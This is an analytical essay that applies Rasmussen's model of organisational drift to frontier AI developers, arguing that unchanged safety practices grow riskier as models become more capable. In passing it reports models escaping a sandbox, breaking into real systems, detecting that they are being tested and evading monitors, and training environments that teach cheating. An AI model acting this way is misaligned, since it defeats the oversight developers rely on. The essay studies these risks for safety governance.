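# How rising AI capability can make unchanged safety practices unsafe

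## Rasmussen's model of drift, and the practices it is applied to

In safety research, drift means that an organisation's way of working slowly moves toward a point where a serious accident becomes likely. Nobody decides on it, but people find ways to save a little money or effort, nothing goes wrong, and that way of working becomes normal. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published an influential model of this process in 1997, and researchers in aviation, medicine and software engineering have since adopted it.

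A smaller literature applies the idea to artificial intelligence, including to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier developers differ from ferry lines and airlines because each new model can do things the previous one could not. A routine for testing or guarding models may therefore work for one generation and fail for the next, even though nobody has relaxed it. On one view, a developer can become unsafe in this way without changing its practices. On another, practices can improve as fast as the models do. It can also be argued that greater capability does not narrow the range of safe practices. Rasmussen's terms, such as boundaries, pressures and margins, make it possible to state this disagreement precisely.

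### A space with three boundaries

Rasmussen worked for decades at Risø National Laboratory, where his group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Because of what they saw in accident records, they turned their attention to the plant operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and finally to managers and lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997) looked back on this work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* and reported that local safety improvements were often disappointing because people adapted to them in ways nobody had predicted.

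Rasmussen starts by observing that formal rules are a poor guide to how people actually work. Whoever writes an instruction cannot foresee every choice a job will involve, because there are several ways to reach the same goal and usually several tasks in hand at once. In practice nobody follows instructions to the letter, and doing so disrupts work enough that civil servants can use it as a form of strike. After an accident, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice, and accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen thought such findings explained little. He wanted to describe the pressures that shape behaviour, and he modelled his description on thermodynamics, where physicists describe a gas through its boundary conditions and gradients without following any single molecule.

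The result is a space in which each point is one possible way of doing the work. Three boundaries enclose the usable part. Beyond the boundary to economic failure, the organisation cannot cover its costs. Beyond the boundary to unacceptable workload, the staff cannot or will not carry on. Rasmussen calls the third the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, or more simply the safety boundary. Beyond it, the people doing the work can lose control of the hazard, and an accident may follow if they cannot undo the step that took them there.

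Rasmussen describes two steady pressures inside this space, which he calls gradients. Management supplies a cost gradient, which pushes practice away from economic failure. Staff looking for easier ways to do the same job find an effort gradient, which pushes practice away from overload. Neither gradient pushes practice away from the safety boundary, and their combined effect is to push it toward that boundary. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay that compares Rasmussen with the safety researcher David Woods, points out that in this model organisations seldom reach the economic and workload boundaries, because the pressure runs away from them, and that only the safety boundary concerns accidents. Woods's picture is closer to the flight envelope of an aircraft, in which a system has several edges and crossing any of them can end in disaster. His alternative deserves some weight where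 a technology can cause harm in several unrelated ways, as AI models can.

Local conditions change from day to day, and people vary their methods to suit, so practice jitters about in the space like molecules in Brownian motion. Safety campaigns and training create a counter gradient, which pushes practice back from the boundary. Because nobody sees the true boundary directly, people steer by a perceived one, which the campaigns help to place some way inside it. Rasmussen calls the strip between the two an error margin. He doubted how much the counter gradient could achieve, arguing that it works only while it lasts, because the pressure it opposes comes from the work itself and never stops.

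### How practice migrates

Drift can happen without bad intent or a large decision. Someone tries a small variation, perhaps because a part was late or a shift was short-staffed. If it turns out to be cheaper or easier, people keep it, and the next variation starts from there. As this repeats, random variations add up to migration, the movement of practice toward the safety boundary, until a variation no bigger than hundreds before it crosses that boundary.

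Drift goes unnoticed partly because people learn about cost sooner than they learn about safety. Dekker points out in *Why we need new accident models* that an early arrival is easy to measure and brings an immediate benefit, while how much safety the crew gave up to achieve it is very hard to quantify, and the decision looks safe if the aircraft landed safely.

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000 after a jackscrew in its tail failed. The screw drives a nut up and down to tilt the horizontal tail, and without grease the nut's thread wears away. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer advised greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had grown to 700 hours by 1985, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months, or about 2,550 hours at Alaska's rate of flying.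 The interval between checks for thread wear also grew, from 2,500 hours before 1985 to about 9,550 by 1996. When mechanics last did that check on the accident aircraft, in 1997, they found wear exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inch. A second measurement showed less wear, and the airline put the aircraft back into service with the same parts.

Each extension was a small step from the last accepted norm, and the regulator agreed to the changes in the wear check. Dekker's account also shows how an organisation can lose the means to notice its own drift. Nobody required the mechanics to record the wear they measured, so there was no series of measurements that could show a trend. The design of the screw stayed essentially the same while the practice of maintaining it changed.

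### Why layers of defence hide their own decay

Designers of hazardous plants use defence in depth, which means several barriers, any of which should be enough to stop an accident. This is sound engineering, and Rasmussen did not argue against it, but he saw that it removes the feedback everyone depends on. Suppose a maintenance team saves an afternoon by skipping a test on one barrier. The other barriers hold, so the team sees no sign that skipping the test increased the risk. In another building, a second team skips a test on a different barrier and sees no consequences either. The risk the first team is taking now depends on what the second team has done, but neither team knows what the other has skipped.

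An example with invented numbers shows how late the warning comes. Suppose a plant has four independent barriers, each of which fails one time in a hundred, and faces a dangerous disturbance a hundred times a year. With all four barriers working, a disturbance gets past them and causes an accident about once in a million years. If two barriers have stopped working unnoticed, an accident happens about once in a century. That is ten thousand times as often, yet a manager could spend a whole career at the plant and see no difference. If a third barrier stops working, an accident happens about once a year.

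Rasmussen therefore concluded that such defences tend to degenerate systematically when cost pressure dominates, which is why investigators so often say that an accident was waiting for its release. The known remedy is to check every barrier separately. In the nuclear industry, the calculation that justifies operating a plant assumes that staff will verify each barrier's failure rate while the plant runs. These checks take time and money, so they are subject to the same cost pressure.

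### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a roll-on/roll-off ferry carrying vehicles and passengers, flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch, in *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, reports that 193 people died, of whom the formal investigation had confirmed 188 that September. An explanation based on human error could consider only the people who should have closed the doors.

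Rasmussen's causal tree begins much further back. It covers six areas in which different people made decisions: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, traffic scheduling, and ship operation. One group of causes together left the ship less stable than it should have been. The tree traces the original stability analysis to the designers, and a shipyard had later added weight with extra equipment. Truck companies had routines that produced excess loads, and passenger management accepted too many passengers.

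A second group of factors in the tree affected how the ship docked and departed. Operations managers had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, and the tree includes the berths there and at Calais, along with a change in docking procedure. It also links the same managers to standing orders and time pressure. The captain planned and the crew organised its work under those conditions, and the crew came to rely on unsafe rules of thumb. Impaired stability and an unsafe departure then coincided one evening.

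An analyst with the tree on paper can easily pick out the dangerous combinations, but none of the people involved had that view. Each was trying to run one part of the business economically, and would have needed to know what several other departments had done to judge whether a given saving was safe. Rasmussen adds that blocking the final act with one more precaution would very likely have only postponed the accident, since something else would have set it off later.

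A single case is not enough to establish that last claim. Rasmussen warned that causal trees record particular events and do not model how a system works, and some entries in this one, such as the layout of a berth, are hard to interpret as attempts to economize. His wider evidence comes from court reports on the disasters at Zeebrugge, Chernobyl, and the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough. A company that drifted for ten years, noticed and corrected itself would leave no court report. The cases are therefore good evidence that drift precedes many large accidents, but they provide little information about how often drift leads to one.

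### The operating point and the marginal boundary

Eight years later, Rasmussen and Richard Cook, a physician, used the model to explain accidents in hospitals. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) named two things that the original figure had left vague. The operating point is where an organisation's practice stands at a given moment, and the margin is the distance between that point and the safety boundary. The operating point is always moving, and the risk of an accident rises as the margin shrinks.

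The marginal boundary is the limit of what the organisation treats as acceptable, and it lies inside where the organisation believes the safety boundary to be. Crossing it on purpose violates the organisation's norms. When people cross it by accident, they immediately try to get back and describe the episode as a near miss. Organisations tend to operate close to the marginal boundary because staying far inside it takes money and effort.

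The marginal boundary can itself move. After a painful and public accident, an organisation usually moves it inward in one step. In long quiet periods it creeps outward. Managers or staff go a little beyond it, perhaps to test whether it is needlessly strict, and when no accident follows, operating there becomes normal. Cook and Rasmussen call this flirting with the margin. Because a near miss is a crossing of the marginal boundary, an organisation that has let the boundary creep outward will record fewer near misses for the same behaviour, so its statistics will improve even though it has become less safe.

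The size of the operating point's jumps matters as much as its usual position. Cook and Rasmussen distinguish stable low-risk systems, which move in small steps far from the safety boundary, from stable high-risk systems, which work close to the boundary and stay safe only because their movements are small. Commercial aviation and nuclear power are their examples of industries where people know accurately where the operating point is. An unstable system can jump suddenly from low risk to high risk. Hospitals can become unstable when they fill up. Cook and Rasmussen call this "going solid", after a steam boiler that has filled completely with water and becomes very hard to control. In one hospital, staff could not move a surgical patient to the recovery room because a patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the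 ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The hospital had no spare capacity, so the relative's lateness held up the operating theatre.

Drift is hard to manage because, according to Cook and Rasmussen, organisations do not know where the safety boundary is. Only accidents give unambiguous information about its position. Otherwise it has to be inferred, even from near misses, which mark a limit the organisation set for itself. They also noted that hardly anyone was trying to track the operating point, as most safety work went into countering the gradients or shifting one of the boundaries, for instance by using new technology to push the safety boundary outward. More recent work suggests that this neglect also has technical reasons. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, observes that many of the useful signals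 for software, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a whole whose parts keep changing, so a monitoring scheme can become outdated before the rare event it is meant to catch. Rasmussen's figure has no units on its axes, so it cannot be used to measure distances.

### What a frontier developer does with a model

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to user input. Developers carry out several activities involving these weights that affect safety. The activities overlap in time, and some begin before training ends.

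Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do to judge how dangerous it could be. Testers might check whether it can break into a computer network or give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training models to refuse certain requests, filtering out attempts at misuse, monitoring what users and models do, and limiting who gets access.

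For security, the developer must protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer must also isolate the test environment, so that a model being tested for hacking ability cannot reach real systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research priority separate from the evaluations themselves.

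A developer's staff may use a model to write code and run experiments well before customers see it. This internal use can be riskier than a public launch, though outsiders seldom think of it as a release. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats it as the central hazard for a generic frontier company, on the grounds that the danger of losing control is greatest where AI systems can alter the company's code, its infrastructure and perhaps the pipelines that train and test them. The company is a composite based on public disclosures, regulation and recent research, and the paper makes no claim about the controls at any real company.

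Developers usually release a model in stages. A developer may start with a few outside testers, then add selected customers, then open the model to the public. At each stage it watches for problems and restricts access if it finds any. If it publishes the weights, it can't restrict access later because it can't recall the copies.

Rasmussen's terms apply easily to this work. A developer's operating point would include how many days testers get with a model, how many employees can copy the weights, and what an AI agent may do inside the company before a person has to approve it. A launch date creates a cost gradient, and an approval form that engineers find tedious creates an effort gradient. His distinction between rules and work also applies, since a published safety policy is a formal rule, and practice is the evaluation, security and release procedures that staff actually follow. Outsiders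 mostly see the policy. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the international scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks but that developers often keep control of key information.

According to the same summary, the assessment concludes that layered safeguards will be necessary, along with measures to make society more resilient. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the assessment, adds that many safeguards are improving but that current techniques for managing risk remain fallible. Layering is a reasonable response to fallible safeguards, but it also recreates the conditions under which Rasmussen expected decay to go unnoticed. If a misuse filter stops working well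 while refusal training still catches most of the same requests, the number of harmful answers may barely change.

Others have already applied Rasmussen's model or similar ideas to AI. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts his claim that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and therefore manageable, and concludes that whoever designs the controls on an AI system should also make someone responsible for watching for that migration. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on a related idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster that engineers had come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier flights had survived them.

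Drift in Rasmussen's sense is a change in how safely an organisation works. AI researchers also use the word for shifts in a model's own goals or values during training or use, but an organisation can drift while its model's values stay the same. Whether a developer has drifted too far depends on both the practice and the model, because the safety boundary is the limit beyond which applying that practice to that model carries unacceptable risk.

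## The argument that unchanged practices become unsafe

At Alaska Airlines, the jackscrew stayed the same while the airline greased and checked it less and less often. The reverse can happen at a frontier developer. Its staff may run the same tests, guard the weights the same way and follow the same release steps for two years, and still come closer to the safety boundary because the models have changed. No author appears to have set out this argument in full in Rasmussen's terms, but developers have published most of its parts, often while explaining something that had gone wrong.

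### The premises

1. A practice is safe or unsafe only in relation to the model to which a developer applies it.
2. Other things being equal, the same practice carries more risk when the model is more capable.
3. Each generation of frontier models is more capable than the last.
4. The developer keeps its practice as it was.
5. Therefore the margin shrinks with each generation, although nobody has cut a corner. If this goes on for long enough, the practice crosses the safety boundary.

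Engineers already treat safety as relative to a system's use when they write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is safe enough for that use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that such cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and ties the claim of safety to "a given operational context". Anthropic comes close to stating the premise outright in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used internally and then gave to a small set of customers. While developing the model, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level", but that such a standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future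 models".

If the safety of a practice depends on how capable the model is, greater capability could make the practice either safer or riskier. A practice might suit newer models better, for instance, if they follow instructions more faithfully. The argument therefore also needs the claim that greater capability makes a given practice riskier. Anyone who thinks greater capability leaves the range of safe practices as large as before will reject that claim.

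Developers revise their procedures all the time, so safety practices seldom stay literally unchanged. The argument still holds if practices improve more slowly than capability adds risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example. Models learn partly by trial and reward in simulated tasks called environments, and a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic had expanded its checks with each model generation, from a handful of automated classifiers to a review of every environment. But by spring 2026 its staff were producing environments faster than the review could vet them, and a person had to rule on each flagged environment. In April the company froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use.

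The case only partly fits the weaker version. The review was overwhelmed by the number of new environments, and that number can grow for reasons other than the model in training becoming more capable. Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which is closer to ordinary drift.

### How capability moves the boundary

Rising capability most directly increases the harm that one failure can cause. A bad suggestion from a model that only suggests code may waste a programmer's afternoon, but the same mistake may shut down a service if the model can change a running system. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one whose conduct came closest to what its developers intended, and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview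 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. It also repeats Anthropic's comparison with a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the guide can take them onto climbs that a novice would never attempt.

Rising capability can also make tests less informative. Tasks that challenged last year's model may be easy for this year's, and a perfect score shows only that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a published account of the model's tests, reports that the model voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

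Evidence from older models also loses some of its value. Anthropic had reasoned that its training process tends to produce models without dangerous hidden goals, because its earlier models had shown no sign of such goals in wide use. It gave this reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than those between earlier releases. Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make them coherently or subtly misaligned. But it had tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 models, and it said the gap in capability significantly limited its confidence that the finding applied to Mythos Preview. A developer that relies on such evidence may leave its marginal boundary where it was while the safety boundary moves toward it. Its staff would then record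 no near misses, because they would not have crossed any limit they recognise.

The strength of a defence depends on the attacker, which may be the model itself. Developers confine models under test to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction, but a newer one kept looking for a way out and found one.

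Weight theft is another threat that grows with capability, even if the model never misbehaves. A more capable model has more valuable weights, which attract thieves with more money and skill. Anthropic concluded in early April 2026 that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses", partly because Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Its use of autonomous agents had also outgrown traditional access control and monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure so quickly that its security could not "operate at a fixed capacity".

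A model that works autonomously for longer has more chances to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one harmful act is then about 0.2 per cent in a task of 20 steps and about 18 per cent in a task of 2,000 steps. The risk at each step is the same, and the developer may have changed nothing except the length of the tasks it assigns. Real failures probably cluster, since a model that misreads an instruction may go on misreading it, so the true figure would differ.

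Long tasks also weaken safeguards that judge one action at a time. OpenAI explains that many controls work this way, blocking an action or asking the user to approve it. A model that works for days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The same approval rule could have worked well for an assistant that stopped after every few steps.

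### A worked illustration

Anthropic divides the risk from a model's own actions into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the company's monitoring and security. With the number of tasks and the size of the harm added, this gives a simple formula:

Risk = N × p × (1 − c) × H

Here N is the number of tasks the model carries out, p is the rate of harmful attempts per task, c is the share of those attempts that the developer catches, and H is the harm done by each one it misses. The figures below are hypothetical. H is in arbitrary units and equals 1 for the old model.

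| | N per year | p | c | H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 |
| New model, same monitor | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 3 | 1.5 |
| New model, same monitor, better training | 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.75 |

The old model makes ten harmful attempts a year, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of them, so it misses one every ten years. The new model is better at avoiding notice, so the same monitor catches only 95 per cent, and the share it misses rises from 1 per cent to 5. Each missed attempt also does three times as much harm, which makes the risk 15 times as high. If better training halves the rate of harmful attempts, the risk is still 7.5 times as high as it was with the old model. To bring the risk back to the old level, the monitor would then have to catch about 99.3 per cent of attempts, a higher share than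 it caught with the old model. If it still catches 95 per cent and customers give the new model twice as much work because it is more useful, the risk is again 15 times the old level.

The developer may believe that risk is falling. Suppose its staff measured c only on the old model and kept their old estimate of H. They know that training has halved p, so they calculate that risk has halved to 0.05, when it is 0.75.

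The formula treats p and c as independent, but a model that could tell when the monitor was weak might act only then, making the risk higher than the calculated product. Using an average value for H can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. The formula also omits theft of the model's weights, which is not one of the N tasks. Finally, it does not imply that c will fall, so monitors' performance on stronger models has to be measured.

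Anthropic's assessment in April 2026 followed a similar pattern. It said that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned release and that its monitoring had improved since the previous model, yet it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating was a judgement rather than a calculation. Anthropic later raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the new rating does not show that capability alone had increased the danger.

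An economic model of competing AI companies has a similar structure and adds time to it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the monthly hazard of a catastrophe as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the company's best model, Ḟ is the speed at which that capability grows, and S is the company's stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, which a count of completed tasks would leave out. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

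If S stopped growing while F kept rising, the hazard would rise, as the argument about unchanged practice predicts. This result follows from Gan's assumption that danger rises with capability, so the model is a precise statement of the premise and not evidence for it. He also assumes that three quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the capability scale, and that a company at full speed gets through that half in about 3 of 18 months. On these assumptions, a developer that reviewed its procedures twice a year could pass through the most dangerous stretch without revising them.

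### Why an audit finds nothing

An auditor looks for places where staff departed from the required procedure, but in the case this argument describes, there are none. The testers ran every test on the list, the monitor was working, and the right people signed the release form. The auditor can truthfully report full compliance, which managers may take as a sign that the company is as safe as it was last year.

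Ordinary drift is hard to audit as well. In the jackscrew case, Dekker observes, a delay that might have counted as an incident before 1985 was within the schedule by 1996, so there was nothing to report. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, outdoors, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through two small panels. They did not report this either, because it was how they always did the job. Dekker concludes that in very safe systems, normal work precedes accidents. Even so, anyone who compared the greasing advice of the 1960s with the 1996 task card could have seen how far the interval had grown. At a developer with an unchanged practice, the same comparison would show no difference between the documents.

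To find an outdated procedure, an auditor would have to ask which model it was last shown to work on. This matters for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan notes that it commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits but does not address how fast they develop AI. Auditors could discover that a control is out of date by testing it against the newest model, but they will miss this if they only confirm that staff operate the control. The faster the models improve, the sooner a clean audit report becomes misleading.

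### How this differs from normalised deviance and practical drift

Diane Vaughan called the way engineers came to accept warning signs before the *Challenger* disaster the "normalisation of deviance". Deviance here means a practice that breaks a safety norm. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, the burden of proof eventually reversed, so that people who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

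Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described a related problem he called practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book studies how two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had gradually replaced the written rules with habits that suited their own work. The habits did no visible harm until the units had to coordinate closely and each expected the others to be following the written rules.

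In both accounts, people's practices change until they are doing things the original standard would have ruled out, so the remedy is to restore that standard. A developer whose safety boundary has moved cannot recover its margin this way, because it never stopped following its original standard.

Writers who apply Vaughan's idea to AI have mostly kept her emphasis on slipping standards. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The worry is that organisations get away with relaxing their precautions until carelessness becomes part of their culture. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* likewise argues that developers tend to drift toward failure regardless of how capable their systems become.

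That paper comes close to the argument about unchanged practice in two places. It recommends that each more capable generation of systems have its own evidence of safety, independent of how earlier ones fared. It also warns that every generation released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. If so, normalisation can help explain why a practice stays the same when it ought to change, and a developer could have both problems at once. But to tell normalisation from learning, the paper proposes checking whether successive safety policies become looser or stricter, and this test would show no change at a company that left its policy alone.

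Safety researchers have described organisations that fail because they don't change their practices. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat draw on urban firefighting and crisis management to identify three patterns of failure, one of which is "getting stuck in outdated behaviours" by relying too much on past success. Unlike a fire crew, which faces changes it did not create, a frontier developer trains the models that make its own procedures outdated, so it has some control over how soon that happens.

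### What developers have said

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said in general terms that safeguards must improve as models do, though they have not always asked for the same amount of improvement. On 4 August 2026, after models had gone beyond the limits of two outside cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that as capabilities advance, "the security and safety systems around models need to advance too", and it wanted testing practices to keep pace. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company said on 18 August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

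By the end of that month OpenAI had set a more demanding standard. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says safeguards have to stay "ahead of the risks posed by increasingly capable systems" and accepts that it may have to pace capabilities to achieve this. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic expects capabilities to improve rapidly and says it must improve its preparedness "quickly and dramatically". In its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic called it critical that "alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance".

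If safeguards improve as fast as capability adds risk, the safety margin stays the same, which is enough only if the margin was sufficient to begin with. After a serious incident, a developer has reason to doubt that it was, and would need to improve its safeguards faster than capability adds risk until the margin had recovered.

Several of these statements deserve some caution because the companies made them while explaining their own failures, and saying that their models outgrew the safeguards is more flattering than saying they were careless. In one of the two evaluations that OpenAI described on 4 August, the testing firm Irregular had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and the model broke into a real website through what appeared to be a basic security flaw. A correct configuration would have kept any model off that site, however capable. But the harm from Irregular's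 mistake still depended on what the model could do online, because a model that could not hack would have done no damage there.

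## The view that practices can keep pace with capability

OpenAI and Anthropic say that safeguards must advance with their models, but they do not specify which safeguard must improve, by when, or what happens if it is late. A conditional commitment settles those questions beforehand. For each new level of dangerous capability, the developer commits to having a stronger safeguard in force by the time a model reaches that level. The developer can therefore agree that an unchanged practice would become unsafe, but argue that its own practice will change in time.

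### How a conditional commitment works

In 2023 Anthropic gave a short version of the rule: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train a more powerful one until it has certain safeguards. People therefore also speak of if-then commitments. Applied to one model after another, the rule becomes a loop:

1. Testers measure what the model can do. They use the best prompts, tools and extra training they know of, since someone who stole the model could use them too.
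2. They compare the results with a capability threshold that the developer has already set. A common one is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must have the matching safeguards ready, such as better misuse filters or stronger protection for the weights.
4. If they are ready, work continues. If not, the developer holds the training run or the release until they are. Testing starts again with the next model.

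Much of this fits Rasmussen's 1997 advice. A company that plans from last year's results, he argued, can cope only with the disturbances its planners foresaw, whereas feedback lets it respond to what actually happens. He considered feedback essential where technology changes quickly. He also thought the most promising way to reduce risk was to identify the safety boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them learn to cope with it. He thought adding margin helped less, because people tend to adapt by using it up. A capability threshold is an attempt to mark the safety boundary before an accident happens.

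Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, adds two practical arguments. He is policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and helped devise these commitments in early 2023. First, people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on a conditional rule, because someone who expects dangerous capabilities to be decades away should also expect the rule to require almost nothing until then. Second, the rule gives executives a reason to fund security. They tend to see the teams that build models as essential and security as nice to have, but under a conditional commitment, unfinished security work could delay the next model. Painter says he has seen companies hire and spend more on safeguards as a result.

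If Painter is right, a conditional commitment can reverse the effect of a launch deadline. Staff normally feel pressure to cut testing short to meet the date, but if the company cannot launch without a particular safeguard, they feel pressure to finish the safeguard. This works only as long as staff believe the company would delay the launch. Painter's organisation advises companies on these policies, so he has an interest in their success, but Anthropic reports the same effect. It developed more accurate filters to meet its standard for models that might help make chemical or biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards into force in May 2025.

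### The margin in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first such policy from a major developer. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. The policy required some safeguards before the company trained such a model, and others before anyone, including its own staff, used it. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model.

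Tests take time, and a model in training may pass a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore committed to repeating its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a developer would have needed to train the model without improved methods, so it counts better techniques as well as more chips. Anthropic would also repeat the tests every three months, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the capability it was worried about.

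Suppose, using invented units, that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so a sixfold buffer means the tests should trigger at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and find nothing. With a fourfold interval, the next test comes at 396 units and triggers. Staff must then complete the tests and stop the run before effective compute grows by another factor of about 1.5 and the model reaches the danger level. With a threefold buffer and the same interval, the model would, in the worst case, already have passed the danger level by the second test.

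In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, the trigger is a marginal boundary, and Anthropic's policy specified how far inside the safety boundary it should lie. The policy also specified what would happen after a triggered test. If the next level's containment safeguards were ready, staff would activate them and resume training. If not, they would pause and check whether the test had been too cautious. If they found that the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down the weights at once, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

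In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 review, which found that the latest tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish a sixfold buffer. Some tests had also omitted basic ways of bringing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings had posed no more than minimal risk to safety. It then extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold figure, because nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence, but kept the fourfold trigger.

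These are reasonable reasons for the change, and a slower test may well be a better one. But Alaska Airlines also had reasons each time it lengthened the interval between greasings, and the two cases look alike from outside. To tell a considered change from drift, an outsider would need to know whether the six-monthly tests found more than the quarterly ones.

### What version 3.0 replaced

These revisions left Anthropic's central promise in place. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes the original promise as a commitment to pause if the company could not implement adequate safeguards before the next level.

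Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split that promise into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. It publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are not binding, and releases a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months.

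In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) attributes it partly to problems with measurement. The company had expected thresholds to be clear, but found a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model was close to a threshold and nobody could be sure whether it had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies, which are the measuring step of the loop, take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

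Anthropic also cites governments' slow action on AI safety, the priority they gave to competitiveness, and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and judged it "currently not possible". A company that had promised to meet that standard before training its next model would have had to stop training indefinitely or rewrite the promise.

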